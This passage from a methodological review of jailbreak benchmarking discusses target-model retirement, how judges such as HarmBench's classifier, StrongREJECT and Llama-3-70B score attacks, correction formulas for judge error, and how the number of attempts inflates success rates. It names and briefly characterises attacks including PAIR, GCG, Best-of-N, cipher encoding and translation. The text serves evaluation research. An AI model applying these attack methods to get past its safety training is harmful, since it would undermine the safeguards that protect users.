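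Hosted models also seem to be retired sooner after release. GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 had almost three years between its version date and its scheduled shutdown, and GPT-4-0125-Preview had 26 months. The first version of GPT-5, dated August 7, 2025, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months later. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but that is unlikely to help someone who only wants to check one number in a paper.

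If researchers still want to use a hosted target, it makes sense to avoid preview versions and check the shutdown date before starting. OpenAI's model list, which programs can query, includes this date when there is one. Storing every response in full is even more important with hosted models than with open-weight ones, because the responses may soon be the only evidence left.

### Open weights still need a machine to run on

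Open weights solve part of this problem, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a researcher has already downloaded. JailbreakBench calls for any new target model to be publicly available on Hugging Face. But many researchers rent access to open-weight models instead of running the models themselves, so they still depend on a host.

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, had trouble keeping its target models fixed (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The team selected ten open-weight models from Together AI's catalog. Shortly afterward, Together AI changed its offerings, and two of the models could not complete the tests, so the results cover only the other eight.

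The team could in principle have run the missing models itself. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a model like Vicuna-13B take up about 26 gigabytes and fit on a single data-center GPU. The largest open-weight models of 2026 need several such GPUs, so a team with permission to run one may still be unable to afford the hardware.

Hosts may also serve a modified copy of a model. One of the eight models was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Together AI offered under a name ending in "Turbo". This copy was quantized, meaning the host had stored its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization usually changes a model's behavior only slightly, but that can be enough to stop an attack prompt tuned to the original weights from working.

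The similar names also led Maple and colleagues to break their rule against testing any model that had helped generate the attack prompts. One attack had used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate prompts, and the team noticed only after testing the "Turbo" copy. The team kept the result, disclosed the overlap and warned that the model may look more vulnerable than it is. For the next release, they plan to compare model weights instead of the names that hosts give them.

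A team can avoid both problems for a small model by keeping its own copy of the weights, with a checksum, and recording the precision it used. For a large hosted model, the team can at least ask the host which weights and precision it uses.

### What models from 2023 can say about models from 2026

JailbreakBench's fixed targets are now about three years old. Keeping them, rather than replacing them every few months, lets researchers compare attacks over time. A team that tests a new attack on the same Llama-2 weights in 2026, with the same settings and judge, can compare its result directly with one from 2024.

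But old targets can become too easy. Prompt with random search already succeeds about 90% of the time on Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Researchers also know these models' weaknesses well, and may design attacks that exploit quirks of Llama-2 rather than weaknesses that other models share.

It is also hard to predict how an old result will carry over to a new model. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some attacks' published success rates, and suggest that the original targets may have been easier to jailbreak than newer models. In their tests, the known attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by about 21 points on average for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when given the plain requests. The larger models may resist old attacks, but they may also have failed to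 process the altered prompts correctly, or the judge may have misclassified their responses.

Testing on a weak model can also understate how well an attack would work on stronger ones. Some attacks hide a request in a code or cipher, and a weak model may respond harmlessly only because it can't decode the message. A stronger model can decode it and might comply, unless its safety training covers requests in that form. So an attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B, whether low or high, doesn't show whether the attack would work on newer models.

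The best compromise is probably to test on at least two targets, including a fixed open-weight model for comparison with earlier papers and a current model to show whether the attack still matters. The result on the current model will go out of date, so it needs a full record of the settings and responses. Researchers may also have a limited choice of current models. Maple and colleagues left closed models for later releases, partly because vendors' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

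## Choosing and checking the judge

A success rate depends heavily on the judge, so a team needs a judge whose definition of success fits its question. The team also needs to know how often that judge is wrong on the kind of responses its attack produces.

### From refusal phrases to graded scores

The simplest judge is the refusal-phrase rule, which counts a success if the response contains no stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". *GuidedBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing jailbreak methods, also tries the opposite rule, which counts a success only if the response contains a phrase from a second list. Such rules take very little compute and always give the same answer for the same response, but they don't check whether the response is harmful. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) describe a request for an advertisement that persuades children to eat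 laundry detergent. The model instead warns parents to keep detergent away from children. The refusal-phrase rule counts this warning as a jailbreak because it contains no stock refusal.

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further to act as a judge. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench's main classifier by training Llama 2 13B Chat to imitate GPT-4's labels. In each round, they collected 10,000 to 15,000 responses from a range of chat models and had GPT-4 label them. They expanded the training set with the responses their classifier labeled differently, then trained again from the original model. After 15 rounds, they had a judge that anyone can download and that never changes.

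A general model can also judge responses without extra training if it has written instructions. JailbreakBench's official judge is Llama-3-70B, which receives the behavior and the response, but not the attack prompt, and answers "safe" or "unsafe".

Other judges give partial credit. The best known is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced along with 313 harmful requests. A general model decides whether the response refuses ($r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise). It then rates how specific the response is ($s$) and how convincing it is ($c$), each from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and then averaged, the score is

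$$z = \frac{(1 - r)(s + c - 2)}{8}$$

A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (4 + 3 − 2)/8, or 0.625. A refusal scores 0 whatever its other ratings, and so does a useless response that doesn't refuse but gets 1 on both scales.

An average StrongREJECT score doesn't show how many attacks succeeded, since an average of 0.5 could mean that half the responses were perfect or that all of them were mediocre. To get a success rate, a team has to choose a threshold, and Davis and colleagues note that the original rubric doesn't set one. They count scores above 0.5 as successes, so a response rated 3 on both scales narrowly misses.

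### An attempt, a detailed answer or a useful one

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model carries out the behavior or clearly tries to, even if the code it writes has errors. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's safety from its ability. If a weak model tries to write malware, its safeguards have failed even if the malware doesn't run.

For a response to count as a jailbreak, JailbreakBench's judge prompt requires harmful content with specific details that address the request. StrongREJECT grades how useful the response would be to the attacker, but the judge doesn't check whether the information is true. The version of the prompt in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes an instruction to pick the higher rating when in doubt.

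Suppose a model writes a password-stealing program that won't run because of a bug. The response counts as a success under HarmBench's criteria. It probably counts under JailbreakBench's too, because the code is specific and harmful and the judge prompt doesn't require it to work. Its StrongREJECT score depends on whether the judge detects the bug and rates the program less convincing. The three standards are closer on vague responses, because HarmBench also excludes very short or unclear attempts.

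The difference between trying to answer and giving a useful answer matters because attacks can make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this by running 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with any request. Since Dolphin doesn't refuse, a lower score under attack must come from a worse answer. The attacks that were best at overcoming refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower Dolphin's scores the most. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions.

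An earlier paper claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce its main example, the full responses contained nothing an attacker could act on. A judge that checks only whether the model refused would still have counted those responses as successful jailbreaks.

Stricter judging standards can greatly lower attack success rates. *GuidedBench* gives its judge a list of points that the answer to each question should contain. Under this scoring, methods with reported success rates above 90% reached about 30% at best. The judge may not explain the whole drop, because the questions and target models also differ from those in the original papers.

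HarmBench's standard suits a team testing whether safety training holds. Measuring how much an attack would help a criminal requires something closer to StrongREJECT or *GuidedBench*. Writing a new definition into a general model's prompt is riskier. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that 13 judge models, tested in five languages, mostly applied their existing standard of what is unsafe even when the instructions gave a different one.

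### How JailbreakBench chose Llama-3-70B

Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 examples. They generated 200 of these with attacks on requests from AdvBench: 100 with PAIR, 50 with GCG and 50 with Prompt with Random Search. Three experts labeled each response and agreed about 95% of the time. Chao and colleagues used the majority vote as the correct label. The other 100 examples came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look like harmful ones.

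| Judge | Agreement with the labels | False positive rate | False negative rate | Errors in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 29 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 37 |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 65 |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 84 |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 132 |

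The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that a judge labels as jailbreaks, and the false negative rate is the share of real jailbreaks that it misses. The paper reports only percentages. The error counts in the last column are based on a set of 190 harmless responses and 110 jailbreaks, which fits the percentages in all six rows.

JailbreakBench chose Llama-3-70B over GPT-4 as its judge because Llama-3-70B's weights are open. Accuracy didn't decide the choice, since Llama-3-70B judged only one more response correctly. GPT-4 was expensive to query, OpenAI could change it at any time, and it sometimes gave different answers to the same input. Llama-3-70B often refused to judge harmful text when given the prompt from the PAIR paper, so it needed a new one. The smaller Llama-3-8B often refused even with the new prompt.

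The HarmBench classifier's 26.8% false positive rate is weaker grounds for rejecting it than it looks, because the rate depends heavily on the 100 harmless questions. The classifier decides whether a response is an instance of the behavior it is given. If that behavior is a harmless question and the model answers it, the classifier may well reply "yes". The prompt for Llama-3-70B avoids these false positives by instructing the judge to answer "safe" whenever the request itself is harmless.

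An ordinary attack run only uses requests from a list of harmful behaviors, so this mistake should rarely arise. Chao and colleagues report that many of the classifier's false positives were on the XSTest examples, but they don't give the number. If 40 of the 51 false positives were on those examples, the other 11 would give the classifier a false positive rate of 12% on the 90 failed attacks.

### HarmBench's own tests of its classifier

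HarmBench reports much better figures for its classifier. Mazeika and colleagues hand-labeled 600 responses from their attack runs, and the classifier matched 93.2% of the labels. GPT-4 with the PAIR paper's prompt matched 88.4%, the refusal-phrase rule 69.9% and Llama Guard 66.9%. The classifier did better on standard behaviors (94.5%) than on contextual ones (90.5%), where it also has to take an accompanying passage into account.

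The 93.2% accuracy is probably a little high, because the team used the same 600 responses to tune the GPT-4 prompts from which the classifier learned and to track accuracy from round to round. The paper also doesn't report how often the human labelers agreed with one another, so it is hard to tell how much higher the accuracy could have gone.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested the judges on three kinds of unusual response that an attack might produce. They argue that any judge should pass such tests before researchers use it.

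| Judge | Refuses at first, then complies | Random harmless paragraph | Harmful answer to a different request |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4 with the PAIR prompt | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| GPTFuzz, a small classifier | 68.9% | 96.3% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |

Each figure is the share of responses that the judge labeled correctly. GPT-4 was least accurate on harmful answers to the wrong request, which it often counted as successes. Attacks that disguise or scramble a request are likely to produce such answers, so a judge with this weakness would overstate their success rates.

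### Why attacks may not consult the official judge

Some attacks use a judge to search for prompts, keeping those it scores highly. If the same judge then grades the result, the attack gets credit for the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. For this reason, Chao and colleagues ban both attacks and defenses from using JailbreakBench's official judge. They may also flag submissions with many false positives.

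The problem grows with the number of responses an attack can try. Best-of-N, for instance, makes small random changes to a prompt and keeps the response that a judge scores as most harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, allowed it up to 10,000 tries per behavior. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then 10,000 harmless responses will produce about ten false successes. The attack needs only one of these to be counted as successful, which can happen without anyone intending to exploit the judge's errors.

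HarmBench has the same rule but provides a validation classifier as a substitute. Mazeika and colleagues built it from a different model, Mistral 7B, and trained it on half of the main classifier's data. They report that it made 51 errors and the main classifier made 41, with 26 in common, and conclude that the two are different enough for safe use.

If 26 of the validation classifier's 51 errors are also errors of the main classifier, then the main classifier has about an even chance of misclassifying any response that the validation classifier gets wrong. If the errors were independent, the two would share only three or four. The count of 51 is doubtful, though, because the paper reports 88.6% agreement for the validation classifier, which would mean about 68 errors in 600 responses. Using the validation classifier in an attack reduces overfitting to the main classifier but doesn't prevent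 it, so a team that does this should still read a sample of the responses counted as successes.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a team knows its judge's error rates, it can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Let $q$ be the reported rate and $p$ the true one. The judge reports a success for the real jailbreaks it catches and for the harmless responses it wrongly flags:

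$$q = p\,(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - p)\,\text{FPR}$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

JailbreakBench reports a 34% attack success rate for PAIR on GPT-4. Correcting for the official judge's false positive rate of 11.6% and false negative rate of 5.5% gives (0.34 − 0.116)/(1 − 0.116 − 0.055), or about 27%.

PAIR's result on Llama-2 suggests that this correction is wrong. The reported rate is 0%, but a judge with an 11.6% false positive rate should flag about 12 of 100 harmless responses. The formula would correct that 0% to −14%. The hand-written template is clearer evidence because it scored 0% on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The judge presumably flagged none of those 300 failed responses, while the false positive rate predicts about 35 flags.

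This is probably because most of those responses were plain refusals, which are easy to label. The judge's false positives probably come mainly from responses that discuss the topic without really helping. The right correction for PAIR on GPT-4 therefore depends on what kind of responses its failed attempts produced. If they were all plain refusals and the judge flagged none of them, only the missed jailbreaks would need correcting, which would raise the rate from 34% to 36% (0.34/0.945) instead of lowering it.

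Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the jailbreaks in the comparison, so the success rate it measures shouldn't be much more than 39%, even for an attack that always works. Yet the first version of the JailbreakBench paper used Llama Guard and reported 82% for PAIR on Vicuna. The team may have changed Llama Guard's prompt between the two runs, but whatever the reason, the error rates from the comparison can't apply to the earlier run.

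Other judges mostly err in the opposite direction, by missing jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks current models by how well they resist jailbreaks, combines three automated evaluators. On 600 human-labeled responses, the combination had a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%. Correcting for these errors would raise a reported attack success rate of 34% to 43%. But the evaluators missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a single correction would leave the success rate too low for biology and too high for cybersecurity.

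*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a simpler correction: multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. In JailbreakBench's comparison, Llama-3-70B flagged 126 responses and people confirmed 104 of them, a precision of 83%. This would lower a reported rate of 34% to 28%. The method ignores missed jailbreaks. Precision also depends on how common real jailbreaks are, so a team has to measure it on its own flagged responses. This is still easier than measuring a false positive rate, because the team only needs to read the responses it plans to report as successes.

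### What attacks do to a judge's accuracy

*A Coin Flip for Safety* describes three reasons why judges' error rates vary so much. An attack may produce distorted text unlike anything the judge saw in training, a new target model may write in a different style, and some topics, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others.

One study ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench behaviors, and collected 6,642 human labels. Four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, were on average only slightly more accurate than chance on a balanced subset of these labels.

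That result is alarming, but it covers only responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful, because the team limited human labeling to those to save money. This filter removed most refusals, and the harmless responses that remained were ones the classifier had wrongly flagged. Other judges would likely struggle with these too. The study shows that judges do badly on hard cases, but not that half of all their labels are wrong.

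People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for the harmful and harmless groups, but the counts are clear.) The sample includes attacks that draw many responses per behavior, so the share would probably be higher for an attack that makes one attempt per behavior. But a team that reports its judge's successes for a Best-of-N attack without reading any of the responses could greatly overstate the attack's success rate.

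The target model alone can make a large difference. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks spanning two to six conversation turns and compared two judges with human labels on five target models.

| Target model | Llama Guard: agreement | Llama Guard: false positives | GPT judge: agreement | GPT judge: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.2% | 60.0% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
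| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 55.6% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 2.4% | 45.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.9% | 17.8% | 88.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.2% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 18.2% |

On the DeepSeek model, the GPT judge had no false positives, so every disagreement with the human labels was a jailbreak it missed. Llama Guard matched the human labels much more often, but mainly because it flagged almost everything and most of the sample was harmful. On the full benchmark, the attack success rate against the DeepSeek model was 26.6% according to the GPT judge and 83.3% according to Llama Guard. Without the human labels, a reader could not choose between these figures. The paper also calls the GPT judge GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another, so it is unclear which model was used.

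Davis and colleagues found a similar spread with a single instruction and three small judge models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For I-GCG, an improved form of GCG, the reported success rate was 6% with Qwen 3.5 as the judge and 88% with Gemma 4. This gap overstates the effect of labeling alone, because each judge also guided its own run of the attack and so may have scored different responses. Each run covered only 50 requests, but the gap is too large to be chance.

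### Asking what question a response answers

Davis and colleagues propose a different kind of judge that never has to decide whether a response is harmful. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads only the response and writes the request that its content would answer. If the response has no real content, the judge counts a failure and stops.
2. The model writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different.
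3. For each decoy, the model sees the original request, the reconstructed one and the decoy, and picks whichever candidate asks for the same thing as the original. It may also pick neither.
4. The judge counts a success if the reconstructed request wins most of the comparisons.

This method was almost always right about refusals, and it narrowed the spread for I-GCG from 82 points to 12. But it misses many real jailbreaks, because a harmful answer doesn't always reveal what the user asked for. On HarmBench's labeled responses, it found 39% to 71% of the jailbreaks, depending on the model.

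The paper shows how much uncertainty this leaves. Let $\varphi$ be the true success rate and $r$ the share of responses from which the judge can recover the request, after adjusting for errors in the comparisons. Then

$$\frac{r - \beta}{1 - \beta} \le \varphi \le \frac{r}{1 - \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the largest share of real jailbreaks that hide the request, and $\beta$ is the largest share of failed ones that reveal it. In the team's tests, $\alpha$ was about 0.4 and $\beta$ at most about 0.06 on average. If $r$ is 42%, the true rate could be anywhere from 38% to 70%. The method is useful for showing that an attack works at least some of the time, but much less so for saying how often.

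### The case for automated judges

The strongest evidence for automated judges comes from Souly and colleagues. They paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of attack, then compared the scores from nine automated judges with the median human rating. All scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Correlation with the human ranking of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT with a general model | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.85 |
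| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| PAIR's judge prompt | +0.152 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| Refusal-phrase rule | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.39 |

In the test run by StrongREJECT's developers, the best judges had almost no bias and ranked the attacks in nearly the same order as people did. The refusal-phrase rule tended to rank them in reverse. HarmBench's classifier also did well, and StrongREJECT's developers had no stake in that result. Reported problems with "automated judges" may therefore be weak evidence about the better ones.

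An outside comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled responses. Five of the judges need a general model, and Mu used the same one for all five, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model modified not to refuse. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, did best. It agreed with 92.3% of the labels on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3% on the first set.

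JADES's developers built the first set, so it may reflect their definition of success, but JADES also did best on the second set, which the developers of a rival judge built. JailbreakBench's instructions did relatively badly on both. These results don't test the official JailbreakBench judge, because Mu ran its instructions on the Qwen model at a temperature of 1 and not on Llama-3-70B.

The second set also shows why agreement alone can mislead. People labeled 73 of its 330 responses as jailbreaks. A judge using JailbreakBench's instructions agreed with those labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that always answered "failure" would have reached 78%. Mu's percentages imply that the first judge flagged 85 responses, of which 30, about a third, were false positives, and missed 18 real jailbreaks. These errors largely canceled out, so the reported success rate would have been 26%, close to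 the true rate of 22%.

StrongREJECT's results depend heavily on the model that applies it. In Davis and colleagues' tests with small models, it detected only 13% to 23% of the jailbreaks in HarmBench's labeled responses. Refusals scored about 0.3 on average. The formula gives 0 to any response the judge marks as a refusal, so the small models apparently didn't mark many of the refusals correctly. A team that plans to use a smaller model can't rely on the good results from GPT-4o-mini or a 27-billion-parameter model.

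Good automated judges come close to human experts but still make more mistakes. Their defenders point out that people disagree with each other too. HarmBench's classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, close to the 95% agreement among JailbreakBench's experts, but this comparison understates the gap a little. If the 95% is an average over pairs of experts, each expert differed from the majority vote on only about 2.5% of responses, whereas Llama-3-70B differed on 9.3% of its somewhat easier set.

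Borderline responses may have no correct label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labeled 240 responses, chosen partly because automated judges had disagreed about them. Even after discussion, they considered only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful, so replacing the judge with people wouldn't have settled the other 108. GPT-4o matched their labels on 103 of the 132, or 78%.

A judge's errors matter less for a comparison if they affect both sides equally. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) shows a good way to check this. It compared four versions of an image-based attack and had a person label 250 responses, with extra ones from near the judge's threshold. The judge's labels matched the person's only 80% of the time, but using the human labels instead didn't change the order of the main results. It did raise one version's success rate by 7 points and lower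 another's by 3, so a gap of less than 10 points between those two could have reversed, as does happen in comparisons between attacks.

### Validating a judge on one's own responses

Published error rates are therefore a reason to shortlist a judge, but they can't replace a check on the responses a team actually collected. The check doesn't have to be expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on five ratings for each of 1,361 responses, or less than $2 per response. A team that tests one attack on JailbreakBench has at most 100 responses per target model, and can simply read them all. For larger runs, it can label a sample:

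1. Write down what counts as a success before reading any responses, including what to do with broken code, partial answers and fiction. Choose a judge whose instructions match.
2. Sample at random from every combination of attack, target model and defense. Include responses that the judge flagged and responses that it didn't, since flagged ones alone can't reveal missed jailbreaks.
3. Have at least two people label each response without seeing the attack, the model, the defense or the judge's verdict. Let them mark a response as ambiguous, and report how often they agreed before any discussion.
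4. Recheck the disagreements between people and the judge, as the team behind *AI Security Leaderboard* did, with the verdicts hidden. Mix in some responses on which they agreed. If people recheck only the disagreements, their corrections can only make the judge look better.
5. Count false positives and false negatives separately for each attack, model and defense that the paper will compare.
6. Estimate the success rate from the human labels, and report it next to the judge's own figure.
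7. If the results lead to a change in the judge's prompt or threshold, test the new version on freshly labeled responses.

For step 6, let $q$ be the share of all responses that the judge flagged, $v$ the share of flagged responses that people confirmed, and $m$ the share of unflagged ones that people called jailbreaks. The estimated success rate is

$$\hat{p} = q\,v + (1 - q)\,m$$

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a defense for models that take audio input, provides an example. People labeled 500 responses without knowing the model, the defense or the judge's verdict. The judge flagged 226 responses, and people confirmed 183 of them. They also found three jailbreaks among the other 274. In a run with the same mix, the judge would report 226 out of 500, or 45.2%, while the formula gives 0.452 × 0.810 + 0.548 × 0.011, or 37.2%.

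The same paper shows why step 5 includes separate counts. It argues that its defense must work at least as well as reported because the judge mostly overestimates harm. That would follow if the judge made at least as many false positives with the defense as without it. If it made more false positives without the defense, the defense would look better than it is. The paper's table combines errors from both conditions, so it can't rule this out, but splitting the same 500 labels by condition could.

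## Counting attempts and stating uncertainty

Even with the same judge and target model, an attack's success rate depends on how many attempts it gets and whether one success is enough to count a behavior as broken.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tests PAIR against Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on 100 HarmBench behaviors. It uses nine configurations, combining three sets of instructions for the model that writes the prompts with one, two or three rounds of revision. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of behaviors and the average one on 39.7%, while at least one configuration succeeded on 88% of behaviors.

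The average is low partly because it includes runs with only one round. With three rounds, the average was 59%. The 88% also comes from more attempts than the 69%. The team didn't rerun the best instructions equally often, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from varying the instructions rather than from trying again.

### How extra attempts raise the rate

Suppose each attempt on a behavior succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1 - p$, and all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

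$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. With 90 attempts, PAIR's maximum per behavior in JailbreakBench, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. With 400 attempts, it is 98%. More attempts raise the attack's reported success rate even though its chance of success on each attempt stays the same.

Real attacks often violate the independence assumption. PAIR revises each prompt based on the last response, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Sending the same prompt repeatedly under greedy decoding should return the same response each time, so 90 attempts provide no more information than one.

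Behaviors also differ in difficulty, so the formula can't be applied to an average success rate. Suppose one behavior in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, and the formula would predict that 90 attempts break about 60% of the behaviors, but they will break only about 10%.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. They used 159 HarmBench behaviors, three attacks, two target models and two judges. Putting each behavior's observed rate into the formula gave predictions that were off by 12 percentage points on average. This method assumes that an attack that fails 100 times on a behavior will always fail on it, so it tends to predict too low a rate.

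Their own method assumes that the behaviors' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $\text{ASR}_n$ is the rate after $n$ attempts, the prediction for a larger number $N$ is

$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where the team estimates $\alpha$ from the data. A small $\alpha$ means that many behaviors have a chance close to zero, so the rate rises slowly. If 60% of behaviors break within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000. Its average error was 1.7 points.

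The method may not work for every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that for many behaviors all 100 attempts failed, while for others attempts succeeded almost every time or only rarely. A single beta distribution couldn't describe this pattern.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to a prompt's letters did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial text. The random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they led 93% to 75%.

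### Extra attempts multiply the judge's mistakes

The same formula applies to false positives. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless response with probability $f$, then $K$ harmless responses produce at least one false success with probability $1 - (1-f)^K$. Chao and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 11.6% for JailbreakBench's official judge. At that rate, ten harmless responses would produce at least one false success 71% of the time.

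This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but responses to the same request are often similar, so a judge that mislabels one may mislabel them all. If it always gave all ten the same label, the chance of a false success would stay at 11.6%. The chance is also lower when the responses are plain refusals, which the judge rarely mislabels. But an attack that uses the same judge to guide its search can push the chance above 71%.

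JailbreakBench limits this problem by accepting only one prompt per behavior. PAIR may try 90 prompts, but the official judge evaluates only the response to the one the team submits.

A judge that samples its verdicts can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked for ten verdicts and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came entirely from the judge's random sampling.

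The study recommends requiring more than five harmful verdicts to get an unbiased rate. But a response that the judge flags 90% of the time would get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time, so this rule can make the rate too low. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 is simpler. The study's exact figures are also uncertain because it used only ten behaviors, though it repeated each attack with five random seeds.

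### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They judged the responses with a refusal-phrase rule, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT rubric.

Each percentage below covers 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models). The second column shows how many responses per request were candidates for the final judgment.

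| Attack | Candidates | Refusal-phrase rule | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (PAP) | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional story (DeepInception) | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Example answers (ICA) | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
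| Translation | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| No attack | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The team read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The refusal-phrase rule counts these as successes, which helps explain why translation into less common languages ranks first under that rule and last under the rubric.

The other differences are harder to explain. The classifier counted no successes for the fictional-story attack, while the rubric judge counted 56. Neither judge was stricter on every attack, since the classifier counted far more successes for translation than the rubric judge did. The study has no human reference labels for this comparison, so it can't show which judge was right.

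The team then changed the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna. Rewriting initially led the fictional story by 64% to 32% under the rubric, but it had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional story had one response. When the team allowed the fictional story five responses and cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds, the fictional story rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

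This reversal doesn't isolate the effect of the attempt budget, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points. If the fictional story had the same 32% chance of working on every request at each try, five tries would have worked on about 85% of requests. They worked on 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

In a third experiment, Llama 2 answered each of the 50 requests 100 times, with no attack and at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software the team used. With one response per request, the rate had been 0% under every judge. With 100 responses, it was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric.

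Even the 50% figure needs checking. If the judge's errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce it from harmless responses alone. One of the researchers read the responses informally, estimated a success rate of about 42%, and mostly agreed with the rubric judge, so many of the successes were probably real. But the researcher had no written criteria for that reading.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. They ran the full experiment only once, on three small models. The rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote or selected prompts for two of the attacks, PAP and PAIR, so it wasn't independent of them. The translation result is still convincing because the gap is very large and the responses show its cause. The order of attacks in the middle of the table is much less certain.

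### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate estimates an underlying quantity, and that two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying quantities and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new drug is better.

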